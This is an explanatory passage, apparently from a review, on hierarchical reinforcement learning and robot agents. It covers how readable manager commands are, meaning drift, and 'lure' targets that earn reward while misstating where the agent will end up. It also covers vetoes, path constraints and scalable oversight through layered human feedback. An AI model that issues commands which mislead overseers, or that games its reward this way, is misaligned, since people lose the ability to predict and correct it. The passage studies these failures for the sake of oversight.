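In SCOPE, a language model used 50 recordings of the game to write two short programs. One divides any recording into subgoals, and the other checks whether the agent has achieved a given subgoal. A small manager and a small worker then learned to imitate the divided recordings and practised in a learned model of the game. SCOPE made the required item 56% of the time and took 3 seconds per game on average. ADaPT, an earlier system that consulted the language model GPT-3.5 throughout, succeeded 52% of the time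 and took 164 seconds.

Lu and colleagues describe the language model's subgoals as far less interpretable than a set they designed by hand, which raised the success rate only to 58%. Their example is a birch trapdoor:

| Source of the subgoals | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's program | 1 log | 6 planks | 1 trapdoor |
| Designed by hand | 4 planks, 1 log | 8 planks | 2 trapdoors, 2 planks |

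Their judgement seems harsh in this case. The recipe for a trapdoor uses six planks, so a reader who knows the recipe can see what "6 planks" is for. But each log makes four planks, so the agent will have eight at that point, which is the number in the hand-designed list. The language model's list shows the purpose of each step more clearly than the hand-designed list but predicts what the agent will have less accurately.

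In another experiment, the team replaced item names in the subgoals with the names of other items and kept the same replacements throughout training and testing. With a quarter of the names replaced, the success rate fell to 9%, well below the 28% of an agent with no subgoals. With every name replaced, it fell to 2%. Changing the labels alone should have done little harm, because the networks could have learned that "poppy" now meant planks, but the checking program still looked for a real poppy. Because the check ties each word to an item in the game, a reader can rely on the word's usual meaning when judging whether the worker has finished.

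It is harder to tell from the words why the manager chose them. The manager trains with an imperfect worker and learns to avoid commands that this worker tends to fail. This adaptation is valuable. When the researchers replaced the manager with a fixed series of achievable hand-designed subgoals, the success rate was only 24%. But a command may therefore reflect the worker's weaknesses as well as the recipe, and a reader can't distinguish the two from the wording.

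A command also doesn't cover everything the worker does. In one sample game, the agent had to make red wool, and the manager's first command was for one red dye. The worker first collected two pieces of string, which the dye doesn't need, and then eight more under the next command. String is an ingredient of the white wool that came next, but the wool needs only four pieces in total, so foresight wouldn't explain all of it. Lu and colleagues report that the worker sometimes gathers irrelevant or excessive items, and a list of required items doesn't rule this out.

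### Codes inside a sequence model

Some commands get their meaning from training on recordings, and people have to work it out later. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a set order. One version used a grid and another a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings were not labelled with the colour the agent was heading for.

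The researchers first checked whether the grid network had encoded this information anyway. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activity. Its accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. The grid tasks had four subgoals, so random guessing would be about 25% accurate. The probe's confidence also rose as the agent's moves revealed its destination.

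A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore changed the activity directly. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that alters the activity e in a middle layer:

e ← e + Ue

Switching on these matrices in the right order made the network complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had seen, with a high success rate.

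So far, the researchers had supplied the subgoals themselves. They then added a second network, the metacontroller, to discover commands without labels. It reads a whole recording, including what happens later, and at each step proposes a code of eight numbers. A gate β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal replaces the current code:

new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × current code

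If one number in the current code is 0.2 and the proposed value is 0.8, a gate of 0 keeps 0.2 and a gate of 1 changes it to 0.8. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix U, which steers the original network while that network's weights stay frozen.

The metacontroller learns to make the recorded actions easier to predict, but it is penalized when its proposals differ from random noise. While the gate is closed, the proposal has no effect, so it can be noise and avoid the penalty. A new code improves prediction enough to justify the penalty mainly when the recorded agent changes its destination. Murphy similarly argues that when goals are inferred from demonstrations, requiring a goal to persist prevents its label from changing arbitrarily at every step.

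### How well the codes match known subgoals

The switching times matched the subgoals almost perfectly. In the example recordings, the gate stayed near 0 while the agent headed for one place and jumped to nearly 1 when the agent turned to the next, even though the robot's movements were continuous. This match depended on freezing the original network. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the code usually switched once at the beginning and then stayed the same, which is a familiar form of collapse.

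The evidence about what each code means is weaker. To build a dictionary, the researchers ran the robot with random codes and noted which code was active when it reached each colour. They then inserted a "go to blue" code in new layouts after the robot had started moving. The robot reached the intended place 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. In another test, they used a code to send the robot from one colour to another that had never followed it in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%.

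These codes clearly affect where the robot goes, but when given the code listed in the dictionary as "go to blue", the robot failed to reach blue almost two times in three. The codes came from different layouts and from random sampling, so a more careful search might find better ones. For now, a reader can learn more from when the code changes than from its dictionary meaning.

The codes were still useful to the agent. The researchers replaced the part of the metacontroller that uses future data with a manager that uses only past data, and trained this manager on the task reward. It learned tasks that the original network would complete by chance only about once in a million attempts. None of the other methods learned them within a million episodes. As with Director, the manager's choice of code shows at most where the agent is headed, not why the manager chose that destination.

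Kobayashi and colleagues hope that metacontrollers will also help people interpret and steer large language models. In their experiments, they could compare the codes with a known list of coloured places. No such list exists for a language model, so people would have to work out what its codes meant without known answers to check against.

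## Checking that a readable command informs people correctly

A command in plain words or familiar coordinates can still mislead people about what the agent will do. Its meaning may have changed during training, the manager may have named a state that the agent won't reach, or the worker may respond to only part of the wording. The agent can do well at its task in all of these cases, so a high score doesn't show that its commands inform people correctly.

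### When words change their meaning

Meaning drift is hard to spot in written commands because the words stay the same. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) first studies it in a game small enough to solve by hand. The manager sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The worker sees only the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward of 1 if the worker pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

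Let x be the probability that the manager names the correct button, and y the probability that the worker pushes the button named in the message. The expected reward is

J = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The pair therefore succeeds when both use the words normally and also when both reverse them. Training changes x in proportion to y − ½, and y in proportion to x − ½, so x + y − 1 changes in proportion to itself. If x + y starts below 1, it keeps falling. Suppose the worker usually obeys at first (y = 0.7) but the manager usually reverses the words (x = 0.2). The sum starts at 0.9, so both probabilities end at 0. The worker then pushes blue whenever it receives "push red", and the pair earns the full reward every time.

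Adding a second task can prevent this. In that task, a second manager sends messages to the same worker, and the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. If the two managers start with the same habits, their effects on the worker cancel at first. Meanwhile, each manager learns to use the words as the worker already understands them, which then strengthens the worker's normal reading. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the worker starts out more likely than not to push the named button, its meanings can't reverse in this game. The proof helps explain why the remedy works, but it covers agents with one adjustable number each, so it doesn't guarantee the same result in larger systems.

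They then tested the remedy in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the agent builds an army and tries to destroy an opponent's base. The manager chooses from 500 common instructions that people had written, and the worker controls the units. Both levels first learned by imitation from 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out, then trained together with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for anything else. One worker trained with a single manager under the original rules. Another trained with three managers, each playing a version of the game with different unit strengths.

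To measure drift, the researchers told each worker to build particular units and recorded what it built. For each type of unit, they calculated the share of cases in which the worker built something else, then added up the shares. The total was 2.98 for the worker with one manager and 1.98 for the worker with three. Some of these errors may date from the imitation stage, so the difference is more informative than either total. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of some other words, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game. A worker that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen wins more often.

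The second test paired each worker with managers it had not trained with. If a worker has developed private meanings for the words, it should do worse with a manager that uses them differently.

| Manager | Win rate, worker trained on one version | Win rate, worker trained on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own, original rules | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Trained only by imitation, original rules | 48.4% | 60.7% |
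| Trained on version D, played on D | 74.8% | 88.3% |
| Trained on version E, played on E | 57.5% | 72.9% |
| Trained on version F, played on F | 73.2% | 87.3% |

The worker trained on three versions won 12 to 15 percentage points more often with the unfamiliar managers. But it was already 11 points ahead with its own manager, so much of this lead may come from greater skill. The record of which units each worker built is better evidence of reduced drift.

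With three times as much training, the single-version worker won 86.9% of games with its own manager but only 59.2% with the imitation-trained one, widening the gap from 17 points to 28. The worker's own manager had probably become a better strategist, which would widen the gap, but so would further drift.

Both workers learned from the game's result, so the later training did not tie the word "swordman" to swordsmen. A worker that earns reward only when a fixed program confirms that it carried out the instruction, as in the system of Jiang and colleagues, has no incentive to change what the words mean.

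### Targets that work as lures

A fixed reward for reaching the target keeps the meaning of a command stable for the worker, but it doesn't make the manager's commands describe where the agent is meant to end up. Hafner and colleagues note that Director's manager chooses its commands "without any knowledge that its actions correspond to states". The manager learns which commands lead to reward, so its training doesn't favor an accurate description over a false one that earns the same reward.

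Suppose the corridor worker moves two cells per step while its target is more than two cells away, and then slows to one. The agent starts at cell 2 and loses 1 point for every step until it reaches cell 10, at the end of the corridor.

| Command | Cells visited | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Reach 10" | 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 | −5 |
| "Reach 12" | 4, 6, 8, 10 | −4 |

The manager learns to issue "reach 12", although there is no cell 12. The command works, but anyone reading it gets the wrong destination. "Reach 11" would work equally well, so the number may differ between training runs. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting 2 from every command, because the same worker stops at cell 7 when given "reach 7".

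A manager can learn this even if it receives an extra reward for predictable results. The agent ends at cell 10 every time it receives "reach 12", so the variance is zero. Srivastava and Jerath mention the squared distance from the target as an alternative, which would register the miss. However, they designed their extra reward to leave the best policy unchanged, and here the best policy uses the lure.

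In Srivastava and Jerath's Ant Push experiments, a reader who connected the manager's targets would have predicted a very different route from the one the robot took. Over 50 runs, the targets criss-crossed the area around the movable block, while the robot followed a smooth arc to the left of it. They explain that the manager kept switching to safer targets when the outcome near the block looked uncertain.

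In *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation*, Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how far the agent ended from its targets under HIRO, HRAC and their own system, SAGA, which trains the manager to issue commands that resemble relabelled ones. Over five tasks with the simulated ant, the average distance was 9.4 to 14.1 units for HIRO, 3.4 to 5.0 for HRAC and 1.7 to 2.8 for SAGA. HRAC solved Ant Maze 83% of the time even though its average miss there was 3.4 units, so a hierarchy can work well even when the agent regularly misses the targets it displays.

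The manager may not have gained anything from these misses. HIRO failed most of these tasks, so many of its distant targets were probably just bad commands. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (2021) describes another possible cause: a manager may choose an impossible robot pose or an unrealistic image because the value function wrongly rates it as close to both the agent and the goal. To identify a lure, a tester could replace the target with the state the agent usually reaches and run the task again. If the agent then gets less reward, the false target was helping it.

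Some targets are reachable but still don't make the manager's purpose clear. In one maze, Director's goal images showed an animation that plays whenever the agent collects the reward object and moves to a random place. A person who didn't know this would see a flash of colour and not know that the agent was heading for the object.

### When the worker follows only part of an instruction

Even an accurate and achievable instruction misleads people if the worker acts on something else. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test like Hou and Zhao's on LIBERO and recorded separately whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot completed the new task. The model π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of trials, it completed the old task it had learned in that scene.

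The old task's object seems to attract the robot. When the researchers removed this object from one group of scenes, π0.5 touched the named object 68.5% of the time, up from 39.3%, and its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The instructions did not change, so many of the earlier failures were not due to a lack of skill.

Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of the words. Their method computes one action with the instruction and one from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

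action = image-only action + ω × (action with instruction − image-only action)

Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 4 cm left, towards the usual bowl, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 cm left. Setting ω = 2 doubles the instruction's 3 cm shift to the right, so the gripper moves 2 cm right. With a separately trained image-only model, this method raised π0.5's success on the new instructions to 21.7% and reduced the rate at which it did the old task to 36.2%. The method has no effect if the instruction doesn't change the action.

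Another approach is to train the manager to write commands that match what the worker does. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that pushes coloured blocks. The manager turns a task such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into shorter commands like "move the green circle near to the green star". For each command, the worker plans an eight-step movement.

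A third network scores how well a command fits a movement. It learned from recordings with human captions to give similar codes to a caption and the matching image and movement, and different codes to mismatched pairs. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The manager and worker produce several pairs of commands and movements for the same scene and task.
2. The scoring network rates each pair.
3. The program selects the pairs with the highest and lowest scores.
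4. An update makes the manager more likely to write the better command and less likely to write the worse one.

The worker doesn't change, so this method can make the commands describe more accurately where the agent ends up without making the worker better at following them. In the corridor, it could favour "reach 10" over "reach 12" because the agent ends at cell 10 either way.

The results don't show whether it succeeded. The researchers compared the system's commands and movements with those in the human recordings.

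| Training | Word overlap with human commands (ROUGE) | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | Average movement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.405 | 0.984 | 0.164 |
| Alignment, scorer sees movements | 0.300 | 0.980 | 0.163 |
| Alignment, scorer sees only images and text (SigLIP 2) | 0.307 | 0.976 | 0.163 |

After alignment, the manager's wording was less like the human commands, and the movements hardly changed. The new wording could still be correct, but a scorer without access to the movements produced almost the same results, so there is no sign that comparing words with movements helped. The worker was also a poor test case, because even when it was given human-written commands, the directions of its movements had almost no correlation with the recorded ones. Wulff and colleagues did not report how often commands and movements agreed before and after alignment, or test whether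 people found the new commands more informative.

The same problem affects robot models that write a plan before acting. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that ordinary imitation training doesn't reward such a model for carrying out its written plan, so its actions may serve a different subgoal. It proposes scoring possible actions while the robot runs, based on whether their outcomes would satisfy the plan.

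### Whether seeing the commands helps people

Researchers often treat a hierarchy as understandable because of its form. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups hierarchical policies with rules and decision trees as policies that people can interpret directly. It lists 20 such hierarchical works, 12 of which focus on interpretability. Finding out whether the commands help someone working with the agent requires a separate test with people.

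Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, ran one in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. One cook was a person and the other was an agent called HA². Its manager chooses among twelve subtasks:

- pick up an onion from the dispenser, or from the counter;
- pick up a dish from the dispenser, or from the counter;
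- put an onion in the pot, or on the counter;
- get soup from the pot, or from the counter;
- put a dish on the counter, or put soup on the counter;
- serve soup;
- wait, or do something unknown.

In a pilot with eight graduate students, the researchers displayed every choice the manager made. The messages changed too fast to be useful, because the manager chooses again at every time step, ten times a second. In the main study, the agent therefore announced its subtask only when the person was in its way, when the subtask was essential for finishing a soup, when the agent had travelled a set distance, or when it changed subtask. A typical message was "Now I'll" followed by the subtask. At least six seconds passed between messages.

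Of the 41 people recruited, 38 provided usable data. Fourteen received no messages, 14 saw them as text at the bottom of the screen for four seconds each, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice. Everyone played four 80-second games in the same kitchen. They rated their workload after each game and answered questionnaires about the agent and the teamwork at the end.

| Measure | No messages | Text | Voice |
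|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who received messages scored about 11 points lower on average than those who didn't (p = 0.14) but improved faster, by 9.3 points per game against 4.6 (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the scores are averages over the four games, these trends imply that the groups with messages started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind, so part of their faster improvement may be recovery from a worse start. The study could reliably detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

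The study did not test participants' understanding, for example by pausing the game and asking them what the agent would do next. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between text and voice, but low effort doesn't show that a person's predictions are right.

Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.78). The trust scale had only two questions, and answers to them were not very consistent, so this result is inconclusive. People who heard the voice felt a weaker bond with the agent than people in either of the other groups, which was the clearest effect in the study (p = 0.003 for the overall comparison).

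Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken intention sounds like a promise, which this manager can't keep. Each message accurately reported the manager's choice at one moment, but the manager made 40 more choices while a message stayed on screen for four seconds. One participant said that, in the last two games, the agent repeatedly announced one subtask and then carried out another. Text was easier to miss than speech, and another participant noticed it only in the last game. The quality of the synthetic voice may also have lowered the ratings. Most participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed the messages less than beginners would.

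Earlier studies also had mixed results. Fernandes and Sardinha describe a 2021 experiment by Paleja and colleagues that used a hand-written hierarchy in *Minecraft*. Beginners did better when they could see the agent's current status, but experts did worse when they received explanations. In a 2024 study by Wang, Chen and Liu, displaying an *Overcooked* agent's predicted next movements improved its coordination with people.

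None of the studies that Fernandes and Sardinha review, including these, is described as showing people an agent's target states, such as coordinates or goal images. The Overcooked subtasks cannot be used to tell whether actions or states are easier to use as commands, because "put an onion in the pot" names both an action and its result. To compare the two directly, researchers could show one group an agent's next action and another group the same agent's target state, then ask both groups to predict what happens.

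### A checking procedure

A designer can run a small version of that test before relying on a display:

1. Before a command runs, someone who can see the scene and the command writes down the expected outcome. For "carry the cup to cell 8", this might be "at cell 8 within six steps, with the cup still full".
2. The same person writes down what the agent would probably do without the command. If the two predictions match, they choose another starting state, because the trial couldn't show whether the command had any effect.
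3. The designer runs the command with the worker's random exploration switched off, as Levy and colleagues do when testing targets, and compares the result with the prediction. Partial matches, such as the right object in the wrong place, need a separate note.
4. After any further training of the manager or the worker, the designer repeats the trials from the same starting states.

The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If a command's results used to match the prediction and no longer do, the command's meaning may have drifted. If the agent solves the task but regularly stops short of the named state, that state may serve only to steer the worker in a useful direction. If changing a word makes no difference to the result, the worker is probably ignoring that word.

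The test also needs enough trials, because a command that misleads people one time in ten will pass 20 independent trials without an error about 12% of the time, and 30 trials about 4% of the time. An automatic check like the one in *Do What You Say* could cover far more commands, but it would compare the result with the wording rather than with what a person expected the wording to mean.

Repeating the trials is worthwhile even when training seems to be going well, because predictions based on earlier trials can become badly out of date. In Ant Push, Srivastava and Jerath plotted where the robot might end up after a command at three points in training. After one million steps, the possible end states were widely scattered, and many lay in an area where the robot could push the block the wrong way and make the task impossible. By three million steps they had moved towards the target, and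 by five million they were tightly grouped away from that area.

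## Correcting and limiting the agent through its commands

Someone who can read the manager's commands can also use them to correct or limit the agent. They can replace a command with a better one, veto it, restrict the commands the manager may choose from, or rate the result so that the agent learns. All four methods act on commands, but harm often happens while the agent is on its way to the target.

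### A wet cell in the corridor

Suppose cell 4 of the corridor is wet and the agent should stay out of it. The worker is at cell 2, and each command lasts five steps.

With target states, forbidding the goal "4" does not keep the worker out of cell 4. The manager can still issue "reach 5", and the worker enters cell 4 on its second step. In 44 of the 100 possible pairs of a dry starting cell and a dry target, the worker enters cell 4 within five steps, and the restriction blocks none of these pairs.

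With behaviour commands, whether "go right" or "go left" is safe depends on where the worker starts. A person could forbid "go right" to protect a worker at cell 2, but that would also stop a worker at cell 5 from walking safely to cell 10. A worker at cell 8 could still be told to "go left", which would take it through the wet cell to cell 3.

A better veto would predict the worker's route and block any command whose route includes cell 4. From cell 2, it would allow "reach 3" but block "reach 5". Predicting only the end state isn't enough, and even a planner like ID-WM leaves out the cells between its predicted states.

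A person who can step in only when a new command is due has to replace "reach 5" with "reach 3" before the worker starts moving. To replace it after the first step, they need a way to interrupt. A rating comes even later, and a low score for "reach 5" doesn't show whether the target or the route was wrong.

The command therefore needs a limit on the path as well as a target. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. If g is the target and U is the set of forbidden states, the worker succeeds when

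s_T = g for some T ≤ c, and s_t is outside U for every t from 1 to T.

Here c is the length of the command. "Reach 5 without entering 4" has g = 5 and U = {4}.

One way to enforce the limit is to subtract w from the worker's reward for each step in cell 4. Under "reach 5", a worker that stops at cell 3 earns −10, while one that walks through to cell 5 earns −3 − w, so stopping earns more if w is greater than 7. Under "reach 8", the totals are −25 and −15 − w, so w has to be greater than 10. A penalty of 8 would therefore keep the worker out of cell 4 under "reach 5" but not under "reach 8".

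The other way is to put a filter between the worker and its motors. The filter blocks moves to the right from cell 3 and to the left from cell 5, whatever the command or reward. It still needs a sensor or a map to identify the wet cell, and it works only if moves have predictable results. If the worker sometimes slides two cells in one step, the filter must also block moves towards the wet cell from cells 2 and 6.

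This corridor has no dry route from cell 2 to cell 5, so a worker that obeys the limit cannot carry out the command "reach 5". Unless the manager learns that the command was impossible, it may keep issuing it while the worker waits at cell 3. In a building with a longer dry route, the same limit would make the worker take that route.

### Staying on the pavement

A delivery robot that follows map coordinates has a similar problem, because it can reach every waypoint and still walk in the road. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the robot commands such as "cross the road to the left". Every two seconds, a vision-language model uses web-map directions, a satellite picture and recent camera images to choose a command. A second model draws a path for that command on the camera image, and a controller follows the path.

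On ten missions in a simulated old town, the system succeeded 83% of the time with perfect satellite positioning and 63% with a drifting error of about 7 metres. With that error, robots that followed coordinates succeeded less than 25% of the time and left the pavement or crossing about ten times as often. The path-drawing model also learned from more than a million examples of suitable routes, so the form of the command isn't the only difference.

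The system also has separate checks that a badly timed or badly drawn command must pass before it can cause harm. Simple rules on the robot reject commands that come far too early. The system cuts the drawn path back to the part on visible, walkable ground before the robot moves, and the controller then steers around obstacles.

### Six kinds of command for a robot arm

The usual command for a vision-language-action model is a whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot". If the robot reaches for the wrong object, repeating the task may not help. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained workers to accept six kinds of command:

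| Kind of command | Example | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" | The final result |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" | The next stage |
| Atomic motion | "move left" | A movement, without naming an object |
| Gripper trace | "move from" one pixel position "to" another | Points in the image for the gripper to follow |
| Point | "grasp at" a pixel position | A relevant place, but not the route to it |
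| Combination | "move left" to the carrot at a pixel position | Several of these at once |

The team started with Bridge, a collection of recordings of a real robot arm with about 38,000 task labels, and produced the more detailed commands automatically:

1. Existing vision models located the objects and the gripper and tracked them through each recording, while a program described the arm's movements in words.
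2. The language model Gemini used this information to divide the recordings into 206,000 subtasks.
3. Gemini then restated each subtask in the different styles, which gave nearly two million commands.
4. For each recorded moment, training picked one of the matching commands at random, and the worker learned to imitate the recorded action.

The new commands added no new movements. Chen and colleagues say that the worker responds to commands because the recordings already contain varied behaviour, and that the method would not transfer easily to LIBERO, where the recordings for each task are nearly alike.

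To find out which commands worked best, the researchers had a person act as the manager. The person could interrupt the robot, type a new command and click on the camera image to fill in any positions. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which prevented them from driving the arm by remote control. With all six kinds of command available, the robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

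The experimenters then limited the person to one kind of command at a time. Traces and points worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the person could indicate an object whose name the worker didn't know. Atomic motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations, such as left and right, and were the most effective kind overall. Task and subtask commands were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for a known object, but were never the best choice for a whole group of tasks. Every other kind did better than whole-task instructions.

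Atomic motions did so well partly because the worker adds useful movements to the literal command. Given the command "move left" with an empty gripper, it tends to move left and down towards something it can pick up. If it is already holding an object, it may move left and up towards a container. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which an arm that moved left was usually on its way to do something useful. This behavior reduces the number of commands needed, but a person who only wants the arm out of the way may see it grasp another object. If there are two objects on the left, the person can't tell from the command which one the arm will approach.

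None of the six kinds of command is a prohibition. A gripper trace comes closest to limiting the arm's path, but it specifies the gripper's route only in a flat image, so the gripper's height and the rest of the arm remain free. The experiment showed that a person can steer the arm to complete a task, but it did not test whether they can keep the arm away from something.

### Whether a manager can use the extra commands

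Chen and colleagues also tried two automatic managers. The first was a vision-language model they trained to write a short rationale and then a command. With OpenVLA as the worker, this system succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary OpenVLA and 66.7% for a manager trained without rationales. The best alternative, a single model that reasons before acting, reached 77.5%. Each figure has a standard error of three to five points, so the difference between the top two could be due to chance.

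The second manager was an unmodified Gemini 3.0, which chose a new command every 20 steps, given the results of its earlier commands. On tasks with several stages, it completed 84% of the scored steps on average, compared with 64% when it could issue only subtasks. Both versions had the same history and were prompted to reason, so the difference is good evidence that the wider choice of commands helped.

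In one failure of the restricted version, the manager sent the command "grasp the screw", and the robot picked up a corn cob. The manager detected the mistake, sent a command to release the corn and repeated the original command. The robot picked up the corn again, and later a mushroom. "Move up and left" might have brought the gripper to the screw, but that command wasn't available. A person limited to subtasks would have been stuck in the same way.

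More choice also makes the manager's job harder. It has to predict which wording will work with this worker, and Chen and colleagues attribute most remaining failures to errors in that prediction. For example, the manager might name the correct next step, but the worker would pick up the object it had just put down. Gemini also produced gripper traces so poorly that the researchers removed them from its options.

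### Subtasks, motions and named skills

Other robot systems use a narrower set of commands. As Patel and colleagues describe them, RT-H predicts a motion in words before it produces the actions, Hi Robot has a separate manager that issues short commands, and π0.5 can write its own next subtask and then carry it out. In all three, a person can read these intermediate instructions, but replacing them helps only if the worker responds to the new ones.

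Further training can weaken that response. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* reports that training π0.5 further on a single instruction made it less responsive to other instructions, and the success rate of the hierarchy built on it fell from 73% to 32%. A designer who improves a worker on one task should therefore check that people can still redirect it.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) leaves out the vision-language-action model. Its general-purpose manager, OpenAI's Astra, controls a humanoid robot by calling skills named pick, place, open drawer, pick from drawer and navigate. Most calls also need a target, such as an object in the camera image or a location on a map, so they combine a behaviour command with a target state. In demonstrations in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot cleared away cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer.

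A short list of skills is easy to restrict. If the designer removes "open drawer", the manager can no longer call the routine that hooks a handle and pulls. But "navigate" still has the wet-cell problem, since the route to an acceptable destination may cross a wet floor. The natural place for that limit is the route planner, which could mark the wet area as closed.

*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) adds a check before the manager commits to a subtask. When the manager is uncertain, it proposes several subtasks, a world model predicts the camera image at the end of each, and another model scores the images. The check comes first because the robot may carry out a badly chosen subtask perfectly, and better motor control can't correct the choice. A person could use the same images to veto a subtask before it starts, but an image of the final state wouldn't show a spill along the way.

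### Deciding when a command is complete

A correction also depends on when the worker stops following the old command. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* compares three rules: stopping after a fixed time, stopping when a detector judges the subtask complete, and stopping after a time the manager estimates in advance. The detector did consistently well. The manager's estimate did worst, probably because the worker's speed varies too much to predict. The detector had access to the simulator's internal data, but moderate detector errors did little harm. Fixed intervals of four to eight seconds were a reasonable compromise between making frequent decisions and limiting computation.

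Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, trained a separate monitor to judge whether a subtask is complete. They used RoboMME, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to remember things it can no longer see. GPT-6 Astra is the manager and a version of π0.5 is the worker. After every 16 steps, the monitor compares recent camera images with the one from when the command began. The worker continues with the same command until the monitor judges the subtask complete. The system then adds the subtask to a progress record and prompts Astra for the next one.

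The system succeeded in 79% of 800 episodes, compared with 84% for the same kind of worker when it received correct subgoals from the simulator. The system called Astra an average of 3.6 times per episode, although the worker acted in about 25 separate bursts. Chen, Fang and Liu tested only the complete system, so the results don't show how much the monitor contributed.

A mistaken "complete" could mislead Astra for the rest of the episode, because its later decisions rely on the progress record. The record lists the commands issued separately from those confirmed, which would help a person find the error afterwards. In one task, Astra also checks the monitor's judgement against earlier images before moving on. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai and colleagues corrupted progress records during training so that the manager would learn to repair them.

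Timing remains a problem. The simulator paused until Astra replied. In early runs without the pause, the worker usually used up its budget of 1,300 steps first. A person who needs several seconds to understand a scene could also reply too late, so a real robot needs a safe way to wait.

### Feedback on separate levels

People can rate the agent's behaviour and let it learn from the ratings instead of correcting each command. Rating gets harder as the behaviour gets longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too long or complex for people to check in full.

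*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) models this idea mathematically. In the model, the manager issues Hₕ commands, each lasting Hₗ steps, and people can reliably judge only sequences no longer than the larger of Hₕ and Hₗ. With ten commands of ten steps each, they can judge the ten commands or the ten steps within one command, but not all 100 steps together. In the paper's essay example, a reader judges the outline and the individual arguments instead of rating the whole essay at once.

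The analysis covers two kinds of feedback. Under cardinal feedback, people give each step a numerical reward between 0 and 1. People then need to rate only the worker, because the program can add up those ratings to score the manager's commands. The worker also gets a bonus κ of at least 2HₕHₗ for ending at the commanded goal. The bonus keeps the worker from collecting good ratings along the way and then stopping somewhere that spoils the next command.

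Yan and Lipton prove that the shortfall in reward, compared with the best goal-reaching hierarchy, is the sum of the shortfalls in the subtasks. If each subtask uses a standard learning algorithm, the average shortfall per episode after K episodes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it, apart from logarithmic factors.

In the wet corridor, this bonus overrides the person's ratings of the worker. Suppose there are two commands of five steps, so κ is at least 20. The person gives 1 for each dry step and 0 for each wet one. Under "reach 5" from cell 2, the worker crosses because crossing earns it 4 plus the bonus, or at least 24, while stopping at cell 3 earns 5. The ratings can still influence the manager, whose reward leaves out the bonus. It gets 5 for "reach 3" and 4 for "reach 5". If there were a dry route of the same length, the worker would also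 learn from the ratings to take it.

Under ordinal feedback, people only say which of two attempts they prefer. If they compare attempts at the same goal, the agent learns which route to cell 3 is better and which route to cell 8 is better, but it may not learn which goal to choose. People may then have to compare the manager's plans too, and there are two ways to ask them:

- With current feedback, they judge a plan by how the worker would carry it out now.
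- With idealised feedback, they judge it as if the worker would carry out every command perfectly.

A person giving idealised feedback on the command "carry the cup to cell 8" assumes that the cup stays full, even if the worker currently runs and spills it. Current feedback takes the spill into account, but the person has to keep track of what the worker can do as it learns. Idealised feedback is easier to give but biased until the worker improves.

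The bias makes learning slower. If Nₗ is the number of comparisons of the worker's attempts and Nₕ the number of comparisons of plans, the bounds on the remaining error shrink as follows:

| Feedback | Rate |
|---|---|
| Worker and manager, current | Nₗ^(−1/2) + Nₕ^(−1/2) |
| Worker and manager, idealised | Nₗ^(−1/4) + Nₕ^(−1/2) |
| Worker only, when its attempts cover what the manager needs to learn | Nₗ^(−1/2) |

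To halve the part of the bound that depends on the worker, people need four times as many comparisons of the worker's attempts under current feedback and 16 times as many under idealised feedback. Yan and Lipton recommend using only these comparisons when they are enough.

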